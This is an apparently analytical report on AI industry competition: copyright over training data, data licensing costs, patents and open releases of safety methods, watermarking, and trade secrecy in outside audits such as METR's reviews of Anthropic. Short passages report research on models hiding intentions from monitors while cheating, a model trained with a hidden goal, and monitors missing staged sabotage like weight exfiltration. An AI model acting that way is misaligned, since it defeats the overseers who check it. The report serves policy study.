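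A data owner can scale its fee to the size of the buyer, but it can also refuse to license to a rival at any price. The trial judge recounted in 2025 that Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal research service Westlaw, refused to license its material to the start-up ROSS Intelligence because ROSS was a competitor. Thomson Reuters used the same material to train its own AI search tool.

Companies also gather data from their own users, an advantage that copyright law does little to change. Vipra and Korinek wrote in 2023 that large technology companies controlled the vast majority of data generated online, including searches, emails and videos, which gives AI developers a reason to merge or ally with them. They thought that learning from users' conversations was so far a minor advantage compared with economies of scale. Data from users may matter more now that people give models long coding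 and office tasks. A company can also deny rivals access to what its users post. In December 2025 the European Commission opened an antitrust investigation into whether Google trains on YouTube videos while forbidding other developers to do so.

### What US courts have decided

In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled that training language models on books was fair use. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that Anthropic could train on books it had acquired legally, including printed books it bought and scanned. But he also found that it had wrongfully taken millions of books from pirate websites (ABC News, *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books*, 2026). Under this ruling, a developer that wants to train on a book only needs to buy one copy.

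In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors suing it had not shown that its model harmed the market for their books. He thought that training without permission would often be illegal, since a model can flood the market with competing works. He also rejected the argument that having to pay for training data would stop the technology, reasoning that companies expecting to earn billions or even trillions of dollars would find a way to pay. That reasoning is fair for Meta, but a start-up with no revenue may be unable to pay.

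The first copyright case about AI training decided by a US appeals court went against a small company, ROSS Intelligence, according to *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026). ROSS had hired a contractor to write about 25,000 legal questions, each with passages from court opinions graded by how well they answered it. The writers based many of the questions on Westlaw's headnotes, short summaries of the legal points in an opinion. In September 2026 the appeals court, the Third Circuit, held that using 2,243 headnotes was not fair use, because ROSS used them for much the same purpose as Westlaw and meant to compete with it directly. Judge Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" (*Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, 2026).

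ROSS could have written its questions from some ten million court opinions that nobody owns. The court said that "ease is not a justification for copying" (quoted by Brinsa). An entrant in a specialised field may therefore have to pay for work that the incumbent did years ago. ROSS had already closed its service in 2021, citing the cost of the lawsuit, so Thomson Reuters had one fewer competitor five years before the appeal court ruled. Other newcomers also saw a threat to themselves, and a group calling itself Next-Generation Legal Research and Technology Platforms (2025) filed a brief in support of ROSS.

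ROSS's system only retrieved existing text, and the court stressed that this was not a generative AI case. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that lawyers nevertheless expect litigants to test the court's reasoning almost immediately in the dozens of pending AI suits brought by copyright owners. The combined suits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft were still undecided in November 2026. A general chatbot is less obviously a substitute for any one source than ROSS was for Westlaw, though news publishers argue that readers who get an answer from a chatbot no longer visit their sites. Until courts settle the question, every developer that trains on unlicensed work risks a large claim for damages, and large companies can bear that risk more easily.

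### The European opt-out

EU law gives entrants a clearer starting point. A 2019 directive lets anyone copy works they can lawfully access for text and data mining (automated analysis), unless the owner has opted out. For online material, the opt-out must be machine-readable, such as a file with instructions for web crawlers to stay away. Research organisations may mine for scientific purposes even if the owner objects. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting opt-outs. How much of AI training the mining exception covers is disputed. The Munich court that ruled against OpenAI over song lyrics held that the exception does not extend to lyrics stored in a model.

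The opt-out rule favours developers that started early, although it looks less burdensome for small companies than a general duty to pay, since respecting opt-outs costs little and whatever owners have not reserved is free. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) examined the websites behind C4, a widely used collection of web text. Within about a year, site owners had closed roughly 5% of all C4's text to AI crawlers, and over 28% of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources. Companies that had already trained on those pages kept the benefit, but later entrants must buy a licence or do without the text.

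### What Anthropic's settlement cost

Alsup's ruling on piracy exposed Anthropic to possible damages of about $360 million to $72 billion. The case covered 482,460 books, and US law allows $750 to $30,000 for each infringed work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, the largest known settlement of a US copyright case, according to The Korea Times' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026).

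That comes to $3,109 for each eligible book. According to the Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* (2026), owners claimed 440,490 of these books, and the first payments, which began in late November 2026, were $2,203.56 a book, about 70% of the full payment. The full payment should therefore be about $3,150 per claimed book, after lawyers' fees of roughly $101.5 million and other costs. For most books, the author and publisher split the payment equally.

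The $1.5 billion settlement was a heavy burden when Anthropic agreed to it. It was nearly twice the company's revenue for the second quarter of 2025, which was $787 million according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). It was also 37.5% of the $4 billion in annualised revenue that The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* gives for July 2025. But the burden soon shrank as Anthropic grew. Its revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), and at that rate it earns $1.5 billion in about eight days. For a start-up with $100 million, the same settlement would be 15 times all the money it had. Damages depend on the number of works copied, regardless of the company's size, so even the legal minimum for the same number of works would bankrupt the start-up.

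The $1.5 billion, however, was compensation for piracy rather than a price for training. Alsup had certified the class action for piracy only, and Anthropic must destroy the files it downloaded. Owners outside the class can still sue, and some have done so, according to Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026). Buying and scanning used copies would have been far cheaper. If each cost $20, all 482,460 would cost under $10 million, which a start-up with $100 million could afford. The greater danger for entrants is that a higher court will reject Alsup's view and require a licence for the training itself.

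### Prices and terms of data licences

Most licensing contracts are confidential, so the prices below come largely from press reports, mainly by Reuters and the *Wall Street Journal*. Shutterstock struck its deals in the months after ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, and the others date from 2024 or 2025.

| Seller | Buyer | Material | Reported price | Exclusive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News Corp | OpenAI | News articles | Over $250 million over five years, partly in credits for OpenAI's services | Not disclosed |
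| Reddit | Google | Users' posts | About $60 million a year | No; OpenAI has a licence too |
| The New York Times | Amazon | News and recipes | $20–25 million a year | Not disclosed |
| Shutterstock | Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta | Images and video | $25–50 million from each | No |
| Informa (Taylor & Francis) | Microsoft | Academic books and journals | $10 million at first, then yearly payments | No |
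| HarperCollins | Microsoft | Non-fiction books, if the author agrees | $5,000 a book for three years | Not disclosed |

Sellers of training data have a good reason to avoid exclusive deals, because a single buyer would have to pay more than all the others combined. One exception was Disney's December 2025 agreement with OpenAI, which was to be exclusive for its first year, according to Disney's chief executive. But that deal let OpenAI's customers put Disney characters in generated videos, so it concerned model outputs more than training data.

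Small companies may be unable to afford a source even if its owner will sell to several large ones. Licences from News Corp, Reddit and the *New York Times* at the reported prices would cost at least $130 million a year, more than all the start-up's funds. Licensing as many books as the Anthropic settlement covered would cost $2.4 billion for three years at HarperCollins's price. These sums probably overstate what an entrant would have to pay for training alone, because some of the fees also buy the right to show current articles in a chatbot's answers, and some buy freedom from a lawsuit. A small developer might also negotiate a lower price or choose cheaper sources.

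### Would compulsory payment raise concentration?

In *Copyright Policy Options for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Gans (2024) modelled how copyright affects society as a whole rather than the number of competitors. If a developer can negotiate with each owner, copyright protection leaves society better off. If an AI model needs so many works that negotiation is impossible, the result depends on how much the model harms creators and how much their work improves it. Gans found that it could be better for courts to decide afterwards whether a developer owes anything. This would spare entrants millions of negotiations, but investors may hesitate to fund a company that could have to pay copyright owners after it succeeds.

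Privacy law offers some evidence. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) studied more than 27,000 websites when the EU's data protection regulation took effect in 2018. Within a week, the sites cut their use of outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics companies, by 15%. They were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17%. Most of the effect had faded by the end of the year, though it lasted in advertising. The parallel with training data is loose, because the sites were responding to legal risk rather than the price of data, but the finding supports the concern that new rules on data can hurt small companies most.

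Whether the payment favoured large companies would depend largely on how a law set it. In the earlier example of legal costs, the large developer had $20 billion in yearly revenue and the entrant had $20 million. A flat fee of $100 million a year would equal 0.5% of the large developer's revenue and five times the entrant's. A royalty of 2% of revenue would take the same share from each, $400 million from the large developer and $400,000 from the entrant.

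For companies trying to build the most capable models, computing is a far larger barrier than data fees. By November 2026, Anthropic had committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). That is nearly 600 times its copyright settlement. A company that can raise enough money for chips can probably pay for data too. Control of data seems more likely to decide who competes in specialised markets such as legal research, where computing needs are modest and one company may own the best source.

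### Paying creators without shutting out entrants

Supporters of licensing reply that start-ups pay for chips and engineers, and should pay writers too. The Authors Guild expects the Anthropic settlement to encourage more licensing. A longer-term argument for licensing is that if models take readers away from books and news, and developers don't pay for those works, people will write less and later developers will have less to train on.

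Collective licences could lower the cost for small companies. One organisation grants permission on behalf of many owners, on standard terms, so an entrant doesn't have to find and bargain with each one. Such a system can accommodate small companies, as it did in American internet radio. Stations owed a royalty for every song and listener, which many could not afford. After Congress passed a law in 2002 to allow a compromise, small stations could instead pay 10% of their first $250,000 in revenue and 12% of the rest. The Swedish music society STIM introduced a collective licence for AI training in 2025. But voluntary schemes cover only the owners who join, and a company like Thomson Reuters would stay out, because its data is more valuable when competitors can't use it. An organisation that represents most owners could also charge a monopoly price.

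Developers can avoid some fees by using open data. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes eight terabytes of text that is openly licensed or out of copyright, and reports that models trained on it performed about as well as models of the same size from Meta's first two Llama generations, released in 2023. This shows that open text is enough to train a competent small model, but not that it is enough to train a leading one.

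Synthetic data, which models generate, is most useful where a computer can check the results. A developer can have a model attempt thousands of mathematics or programming problems and train it on the correct solutions, but no similar test exists for a news story or a legal summary. Vipra and Korinek point out that generating data takes computing power, so synthetic data replaces one barrier with another that favours the same large companies. An entrant can save effort by generating the data with a stronger company's model, but may then breach that company's terms of use.

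## Do companies share their safety methods?

AI companies share many of their safety methods, though they guard their data and their cheapest training methods. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta have all released safety research, software or models that competitors can use, and they have few known patents on safety. They share general techniques more readily than the versions they run in their own products.

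### Patents on safety methods

Most of the known safety filings from the newer developers are OpenAI's. The table shows four that PatentVest describes. *OpenAI Patent List* explains that a US patent document's number ends in A1 if it is an application and in B1 or B2 if it is a granted patent. The patent office may since have granted or refused the two applications in the table.

| Purpose | What the filing describes | Document | Status |
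|---|---|---|---|
| Removing personal data | A large model teaches a small one to tell private names from public ones and delete the private ones | US12387007B2 | Granted |
| Checking customers' assistants | A model tests each custom version of ChatGPT against OpenAI's policies before it goes live | US12406207B2 | Granted |
| Content filtering | A classifier detects sexual, hateful, violent and self-harm material, after repeated rounds of cleaning its training data | US2024362421A1 | Application |
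| Monitoring an agent | A safety layer reads an AI agent's account of its next action and blocks the action if it looks dangerous | US2025348183A1 | Application |

These descriptions come mainly from the technical part of each document, and the claims are usually narrower. The patent on checking assistants, for example, describes a platform for building assistants. If its claims require the platform, a rival could use the automated check alone without infringing.

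OpenAI has also published some of what it tried to patent. *A holistic approach to undesired content detection in the real world* (2024) explains how OpenAI built its content filter, and the method closely resembles the one in the patent application. A competitor can learn the technique from the paper but would need permission to use whatever is covered by any patent eventually granted. OpenAI pledged in *Our approach to patents* (2025) to use its patents only defensively.

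The companies that made training from human feedback famous have filed few patents on it. In the small set of filings behind PatSnap's *RLHF for AI Agents* (2025), the Royal Bank of Canada leads with at least eight, followed by Google with three and DeepMind and Sony with two each. These figures don't separate applications from grants, and a different search would probably change the order.

Anthropic seems to have left its main alignment method, "constitutional AI", unpatented. In this method, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles, and the developer trains it on the revisions. The model then compares pairs of answers by the same principles, and its choices replace many of the human ratings used in further training. Anthropic published the method in December 2022, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency*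 (2025). It then had one year to file for a patent, and applications usually stay confidential for 18 months, so any application should have been public by mid-2025. A year later, PatentVest listed no such application. Anthropic could have asked the patent office to keep a US-only application confidential until grant, but there is no sign that it did.

Watermarking, which hides a detectable pattern in AI-generated content, has more varied owners. The Daily Upside's *Intel’s AI Watermarking Patent Signals Big Tech’s Responsible AI Push* describes an Intel filing on tracing content to the model that made it. It also mentions that Nvidia has tried to patent a watermark for AI-generated audio, and Sony a way of marking deepfakes. According to TREA, the digital watermarking specialist Digimarc received several patents in August 2023 alone, though one concerns marking physical items. A promise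 by the leading AI developers not to enforce their patents would not bind owners like these.

Patents on interpretability, the study of how a model's internal workings produce its behaviour, are harder to find among the newer developers. PatentVest sorts OpenAI's portfolio into 13 groups, none of which concerns interpretability. It also found no OpenAI patents on evaluating models. Infringement of such patents would be hard to detect, as it is for patents on training methods.

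### What the licences allow

A company can publish a method and still hold a patent on it, so users of a free release need to know whether its licence covers patents.

| Release | Licence | Does it cover the owner's patents? |
|---|---|---|
| SynthID-Text, Google DeepMind's watermarking code (2024) | Apache 2.0 | Yes, for the released code |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, OpenAI's models for classifying harmful content (2025) | Apache 2.0 | Yes, for the released models |
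| Privacy Filter, OpenAI's model for removing personal data (2026) | Apache 2.0 | Yes, for the released model |
| Llama Guard 4, Meta's content filter (2025) | Llama 4 Community License | Yes, for Meta's rights in the released model, with conditions |
| Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing how models behave (2025) | MIT | Not mentioned |
| Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for its models' behaviour (2025) | CC0 | No |
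| Claude's constitution (2026) | CC0 | No |

Under the Apache licence, everyone who contributes to a release also licenses the patents that their contribution would otherwise infringe. Users who sue, claiming that the release infringes their own patents, lose that patent licence. The MIT licence lets people use and sell the software but doesn't mention patents. A court might read it as implying permission to use the owner's patents, since a right to use software would be worth little if its owner could sue the user for patent infringement. CC0 waives copyright as far as the law allows but expressly does not waive or license patent rights.

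OpenAI has a granted patent on removing personal data, and it has also released Privacy Filter, a free model that serves the same purpose. The model finds eight kinds of personal information, including names, addresses and passwords. It can run on a user's own computer, so the text doesn't have to be sent to a server. Its Apache licence permits people to use the model even if doing so would otherwise infringe the patent. But a company that trained a different model by the patented method would have to rely on OpenAI's pledge. OpenAI itself uses a specially trained version, which it has not said it will release.

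The two CC0 documents state how a model should behave, which is only part of a safety method. Anthropic's first public constitution, from May 2023, had 58 principles in about 1,200 words. The current one has over 20,000 words, according to a Lawfare podcast. Anyone can copy it, but a competitor would still need training data and a procedure to make a model follow it. The 2022 paper describes a procedure, though Anthropic may have improved on it since.

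Anthropic published the method behind its constitutional classifiers, which are filters that look for attempts to obtain dangerous information, but did not release the filters it uses. A 2025 paper by its researchers describes how to generate training examples from written rules and train the filters on them. A competitor can build similar filters from the paper, but attackers have no copy of Anthropic's filters to practise against.

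### How Google's watermark reached Claude

In August 2026, Anthropic announced that future Claude models would watermark their text using a version of SynthID-Text, a safety method published by its direct competitor Google DeepMind.

A language model often has several suitable choices for the next word, such as "grey" or "overcast" to describe the weather, and normally picks among them at random. To watermark text, SynthID-Text draws a set of candidates according to the model's probabilities. It then uses a secret key and the preceding words to give each candidate a score, usually 0 or 1, and pairs the candidates in a knockout tournament. The candidate with the higher score wins each match, with ties broken at random, and every round uses new scores. Anyone with the key can later recalculate the scores of the words in a text, which are higher on average in watermarked text than in text written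 without the key.

*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, a paper in *Nature*, describes a test of a watermarking method on roughly 20 million responses from Google's Gemini chatbot. The share of positive ratings differed by only 0.01 percentage points between watermarked and ordinary responses. On a smaller model, watermarking slowed text generation by 0.57%. Google DeepMind released the code in October 2024 (Axios, *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool*, 2024) under the Apache licence (Google DeepMind, *SynthID Text*, 2024).

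Anthropic could have used the method from then on, but waited almost two years. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) says the company acted to comply with the EU's AI Act, which requires providers to mark AI-generated content. OpenAI had developed its own text watermark by 2024 but had not put it into ChatGPT by July 2025, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Watermarking* (2025). Free access made compliance easier, but Anthropic seems to have adopted the method because of the law.

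The companies share the watermarking method but keep their keys secret. Anthropic can use its key to show that Claude probably helped to write a text, but not to identify text from Gemini. Someone checking a student's essay would therefore need access to each company's detector. Publishing the keys would not solve this, because it would make the watermarks easier to remove or forge.

### When sharing pays

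A company that discovers a safety method has to weigh the value of exclusivity against the benefit of safer competitors. Suppose exclusivity is worth 10 to the company, in any unit of money, and an accident at a rival would cost the company 1,000, perhaps because governments would restrict all developers or customers would stop trusting AI. If sharing the method lowers the chance of such an accident by two percentage points, the expected gain is 2% of 1,000, or 20, so the company is better off by 10 if it shares.

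Different assumptions reverse the result:

| Situation | Cost of sharing | Gain from sharing | Owner's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10 | 2% × 1,000 = 20 | Share |
| Safety sells products, so exclusivity is worth 30 | 30 | 20 | Keep |
| The owner bears only 200 of the 1,000 in harm | 10 | 2% × 200 = 4 | Keep |
| The method also improves capabilities, costing the owner a further 15 in sales | 25 | 20 | Keep |

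Safety can help a company sell its models. A bank, for instance, may choose the model least likely to reveal customers' data. A company that advertises itself as the safest developer therefore has a commercial reason to withhold methods that would make its competitors' models safer. It can reduce this conflict between sales and wider safety by sharing its methods and competing on how well it applies them.

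If the owner bears little of the harm, its best choice differs from society's. Keeping the method to itself saves the owner 10 but exposes everyone else to 16 in expected losses, which is 2% of the 800 they would bear. A rival's accident might also benefit the owner by sending it customers. Laws that made each developer pay for its own accidents would not solve this problem, because they would give the rival a reason to want the method but give the owner no reason to share it. The rival could offer to buy a licence, but only if it knew the method existed and what it was worth.

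Safety methods that also improve capabilities are the hardest to share. Training from human feedback began partly as safety research, but it also made chatbots useful enough to sell. Sharing such a method may also reduce risk by less than two points, because it makes the rival's model more powerful as well as better behaved. If the risk fell by only half a point, the gain would be 5, which is less than even the original cost of 10.

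The calculation also depends on whether competitors adopt the method. If the chance that the rival does so is only 50%, the expected gain falls to 10 and the owner has no reason to prefer either choice. If three rivals adopt it and each becomes two points safer, the gain is about 60. By this reasoning, watermarking is easy to share, since it costs almost nothing to run and does not make a competitor's model more capable.

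After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear power companies set up an institute to inspect each other's plants and exchange safety information, because they expected another accident anywhere to threaten the whole industry. But most of them had local monopolies and did not compete for customers, so they had less to lose by sharing than AI developers would.

### Does sharing make the industry safer?

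In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that openness about safety techniques and goals seemed beneficial, whether one cares mainly about people alive today or about future generations. He was less sure about sharing source code and scientific results, because this could narrow the gap between competitors just before someone develops very advanced AI.

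He worried that openness about capabilities could take away the time a leading company needs to be careful. A company that is 12 months ahead can spend six months testing a model and still release it first. If published research cuts its lead to two months, running the same tests would let a competitor release first. The result could be a race that a company can win only by skipping precautions that slow it down.

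Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, reaches the opposite result for capabilities under ideal conditions. The paper models several developers competing for a commercial prize, where a catastrophe caused by any of them destroys what all of them have at stake. Each developer can improve its chance of winning by going faster, but it considers only its own share of the danger this adds. In the model, three competing developers take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human experts in every field. If a rule set the same pace for all three to maximise their joint payoff, this would take 69 months.

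In Gan's model, if every developer published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, so speed would no longer help to win the prize. Each company's research would also advance the whole industry, so each would take account of all the danger it added. The companies would slow to the pace of the common rule. However, Gan notes that publication delays and private research would restore some of the incentive to race, and the model leaves out foreign rivals. In practice, openness is partial, so Bostrom's concern is more relevant to current policy than Gan's ideal case.

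Gan does not model the sharing of safety methods directly, but a related calculation suggests how developers might respond to it. Gan assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe in the baseline. Making safety research 25% more productive for everyone would reduce that to 63% if developers kept the same pace. But they would feel able to race harder, raising the share of computing they use for capabilities from 50% to 61%, so the risk would fall only to 66%. For the larger improvements Gan tested, faster racing cancelled 26 to 34% of the benefit.

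The 75% figure is an assumption from a scenario, so these results cannot predict actual risk. They do show why better safety methods may reduce danger by less than engineers expect. Sharing such methods would still help in this model, because most of the benefit remains.

### How much safety research companies publish

The best count is in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), which found 80 technical safety papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. That is between two and three a month from the three companies combined.

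About 39% of the papers were about better ways to train models from human feedback, including feedback that AI helps to provide. Another 24% were about interpretability, 13% about making models behave well when given unusual or hostile inputs, and 11% about testing for dangerous capabilities. Only one paper described deliberately creating a model with a harmful tendency in order to study it. None dealt mainly with "control", which means limiting the damage a model could do if its developers had failed to align it.

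Nobody seems to have repeated the count, but both neglected areas have since grown. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and had teams of researchers try to discover it. The same year, OpenAI published experiments on using one model to check another's reasoning for signs of cheating. OpenAI found that penalising the suspicious thoughts could teach a model to hide its intentions while it continued to cheat. Sharing this result is valuable because a competitor might otherwise make the same mistake without noticing.

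The number of papers does not show what fraction of their safety research companies publish. Delaney and colleagues list several reasons for withholding results: they may help competitors or foreign governments, teach attackers how to defeat a defence, or take too long to write up. They consider interpretability fairly safe to publish and some work on resisting attacks better kept private. Human feedback was the largest category even though it improves products. This does not necessarily contradict the worked example, because companies probably also do more research on human feedback and could publish many papers while keeping a larger share of it secret.

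There is some evidence of tighter control over publication. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month delay for "strategic" papers on generative AI and made publication harder to approve. Such a rule could apply to any safety method that also makes models more capable, even though it does not target safety research.

### Volvo's seat belt

People who want companies to share safety technology often cite Volvo. Its engineer Nils Bohlin designed the modern three-point seat belt, which crosses the chest and hips, and Volvo began fitting it in 1959. The company says it let every other carmaker use the patent for free and that the belt has saved more than a million lives.

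The United States granted Volvo the seat belt patent in 1962, as number 3,043,625. The free licence is harder to confirm, since most retellings seem to rest on Volvo's later accounts rather than on a licence or announcement from the time. Volvo is not known to have sued another carmaker over the belt, which is consistent with a free licence but also with paid licences that nobody disputed.

Volvo owned only part of the idea, because two Americans, Roger Griswold and Hugh DeHaven, had received a US patent on an earlier three-point belt in 1955. Bohlin's improvement anchored the belt low beside the hip, so it stayed in place and the wearer could fasten it with one hand.

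Access to the patent did not bring rapid adoption. US rules first required shoulder belts in the front seats of new cars in 1968, and fewer than one in six Americans in front seats wore a belt in the early 1980s, before states began to require it. Legal requirements led to much of the adoption, as they did with Google's watermark.

If Volvo's account is right, the company gave up more than the worked example would predict, because safety helped to sell its cars and a death in a competitor's car did its business almost no harm. It may have acted out of principle or for its reputation, and an AI company could do the same. But rivals could copy a seat belt by looking at one, so Volvo only had to permit its use. An AI company that uses a safety method in secret would also have to explain it.

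## Does trade secrecy hinder outside safety checks?

A company can publish a safety method without showing how well it applies that method to its own models. To judge that, outsiders need facts about the models, such as what went into training, what the tests found and how often the monitoring fails. Many of these facts can be trade secrets, and publishing them would end their trade secret protection.

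The conflict between trade secrecy and outside checks predates chatbots. In *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Katyal (2019) objects that US courts often deny criminal defendants the source code of software that produced evidence against them. Eric Loomis challenged his Wisconsin prison sentence because the judge had seen a computer-generated risk score, and the company behind the score would not reveal how it weighed each factor. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence in 2016 but required future reports to warn judges about the secrecy.

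### The public, regulators and auditors

Trade secret law allows outside safety checks. Information remains a trade secret if a developer shares it only with people who must keep it confidential, so the developer can show a regulator or an auditor things it would never publish.

| Recipient | What it can see | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The public | What the developer publishes, after redactions | Readers cannot tell whether the missing parts would change their minds |
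| A regulator | What the law lets it demand | It may lack the experts to analyse the material, and it cannot publish the secrets |
| An auditor who has promised confidentiality | What the developer agrees to show | The developer usually chooses the auditor and negotiates the terms |

Each extra recipient of a secret also adds a way for it to leak. *Update on Security at METR* (2026) describes two security incidents at METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that gave them paid use of public models. In May, they tried to reach internal data through a part of METR's systems that it had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. Developers therefore have a legitimate reason to limit what they share, but they can reduce the risk by having auditors work on the developer's own computers.

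### What the rules require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its heaviest duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must "clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risks (statute quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025). When they release a new model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and disclose whether outside evaluators took part (as the law firm ZwillGen explains), but they do not have to use any.

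California's *SB 53* lets developers make redactions "necessary to protect" their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security. A developer that does so must "describe the character and justification of the redaction", as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the full text for five years. Developers don't need approval before redacting, so they initially judge their own claims to secrecy, but the state's attorney general could later check the full text to see whether a redaction was necessary.

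The state government receives more information than the public. Developers must send assessments of catastrophic risk to California's Office of Emergency Services, according to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The office may pass incident reports to lawmakers and other agencies, but it must first consider the risk to trade secrets, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). SB 53 also exempts the reports from California's public records law, so a journalist cannot obtain them by request.

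The EU's AI Act gives regulators more power to examine a company's models and records. Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, "including its training and testing process and the results of its evaluation", and to provide it to the EU's AI Office on request. Under Article 92, the European Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model and can request access to it, "including source code". A developer cannot refuse merely because the material is a trade secret, but Article 78 requires officials to protect "confidential business information or trade secrets".

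The public gets much less under the Act. Developers must publish "a sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training", but the Act's preamble says it should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed". Under the Commission's template, developers name large public datasets and the top 10% of scraped web domains, ranked by how much content they took from each. Smaller companies may list fewer domains. Such a summary can help a newspaper find out whether a developer copied its site, but it is of little use for judging whether a model will behave safely.

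Neither law requires every frontier developer to hire an independent auditor of its choosing and publish the result. A voluntary American pledge goes further on outside audits. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that companies that signed the White House accord in September 2026 promised to "partner with independent external auditors or evaluators". Anthropic works with METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. The pledge's effect will depend on what the auditors may see and whether they may publish their findings.

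### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic's dealings with METR show how much those terms matter. Companies do sometimes publish facts that embarrass them, as Anthropic did in a 186-page risk report in August 2026. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend, from "very low" in its previous report to "low". It also disclosed an eleven-month gap in its safety classifiers, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary.

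METR read an internal version of Anthropic's Risk Report that contained material missing from the public one. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as their best guess that the risk was low, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

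A few examples can be more useful than a statistic. Suppose a company publishes that its monitor caught 95 of 100 staged sabotage attempts. The monitor may be good enough if the five it missed were attempts to delete temporary files, but not if they were attempts to copy the model's weights to an outside server. The success rate is 95% in either case, so outsiders can't tell which is true without seeing the five failures.

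METR also had limited evidence. Jurkovic and colleagues relied solely on the internal report, so they were assessing Anthropic's account of its monitoring and could not test the system. They also could not establish whether the examples were typical. Readers of the review had even less evidence, because they could see METR's conclusion about the examples but could not examine them.

Anthropic could also have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues report that it redacted nothing and that its comments led to minor changes but altered no conclusions. Even an unused veto can influence a review, because an evaluator who wants to publish has a reason to be tactful. This review was critical enough to suggest that METR did not hold back much.

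It is less clear that trade secrecy explains the missing examples. Anthropic's general reasons for withholding safety information are that some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Examples of what a monitor missed seem more useful to an attacker than to a competitor. But outsiders cannot tell which reason applies, and a company can cite security when its real concern is commercial or reputational.

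Anthropic has since given METR better terms. On 15 October it announced that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. Akinai (2026), writing for a Japanese news site, reports that the six-member team receives company hardware and office space, and that Anthropic cannot veto its risk analysis. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on a private version of the risk report and extensive other confidential data. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose any redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material.

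This second review concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic had told the public that AI was accelerating its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In private, its central estimate was just under two, and it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. The public statement was consistent with that number, but it suggested a comfortable margin when there was almost none.

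An evaluator who has both the public and the private version can warn readers about such gaps. METR did something similar in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The report stated that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. That statement is valuable, but the public has to trust METR instead of the developer.

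Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that this is not enough. She wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions. Readers could then tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one. Developers, who find it legally and socially difficult to exchange details in private, would also learn from each other. She accepts that intellectual property will require some redactions. She cites METR's investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face as a good example, but even there METR described its methods and left out its prompts and code.

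Her proposal would put developers at some disadvantage, because competitors could use the disclosed details to copy a monitoring system and save money on building their own. But the disadvantage is small compared with that of publishing a training method, and developers already give away many safety tools.

### Is secrecy good for security?

Computer security experts have argued for decades about whether hiding how a system works protects it. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) traces the case for openness to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should remain safe even if the enemy got hold of the system. Only the key, which its users can change, should have to stay secret.

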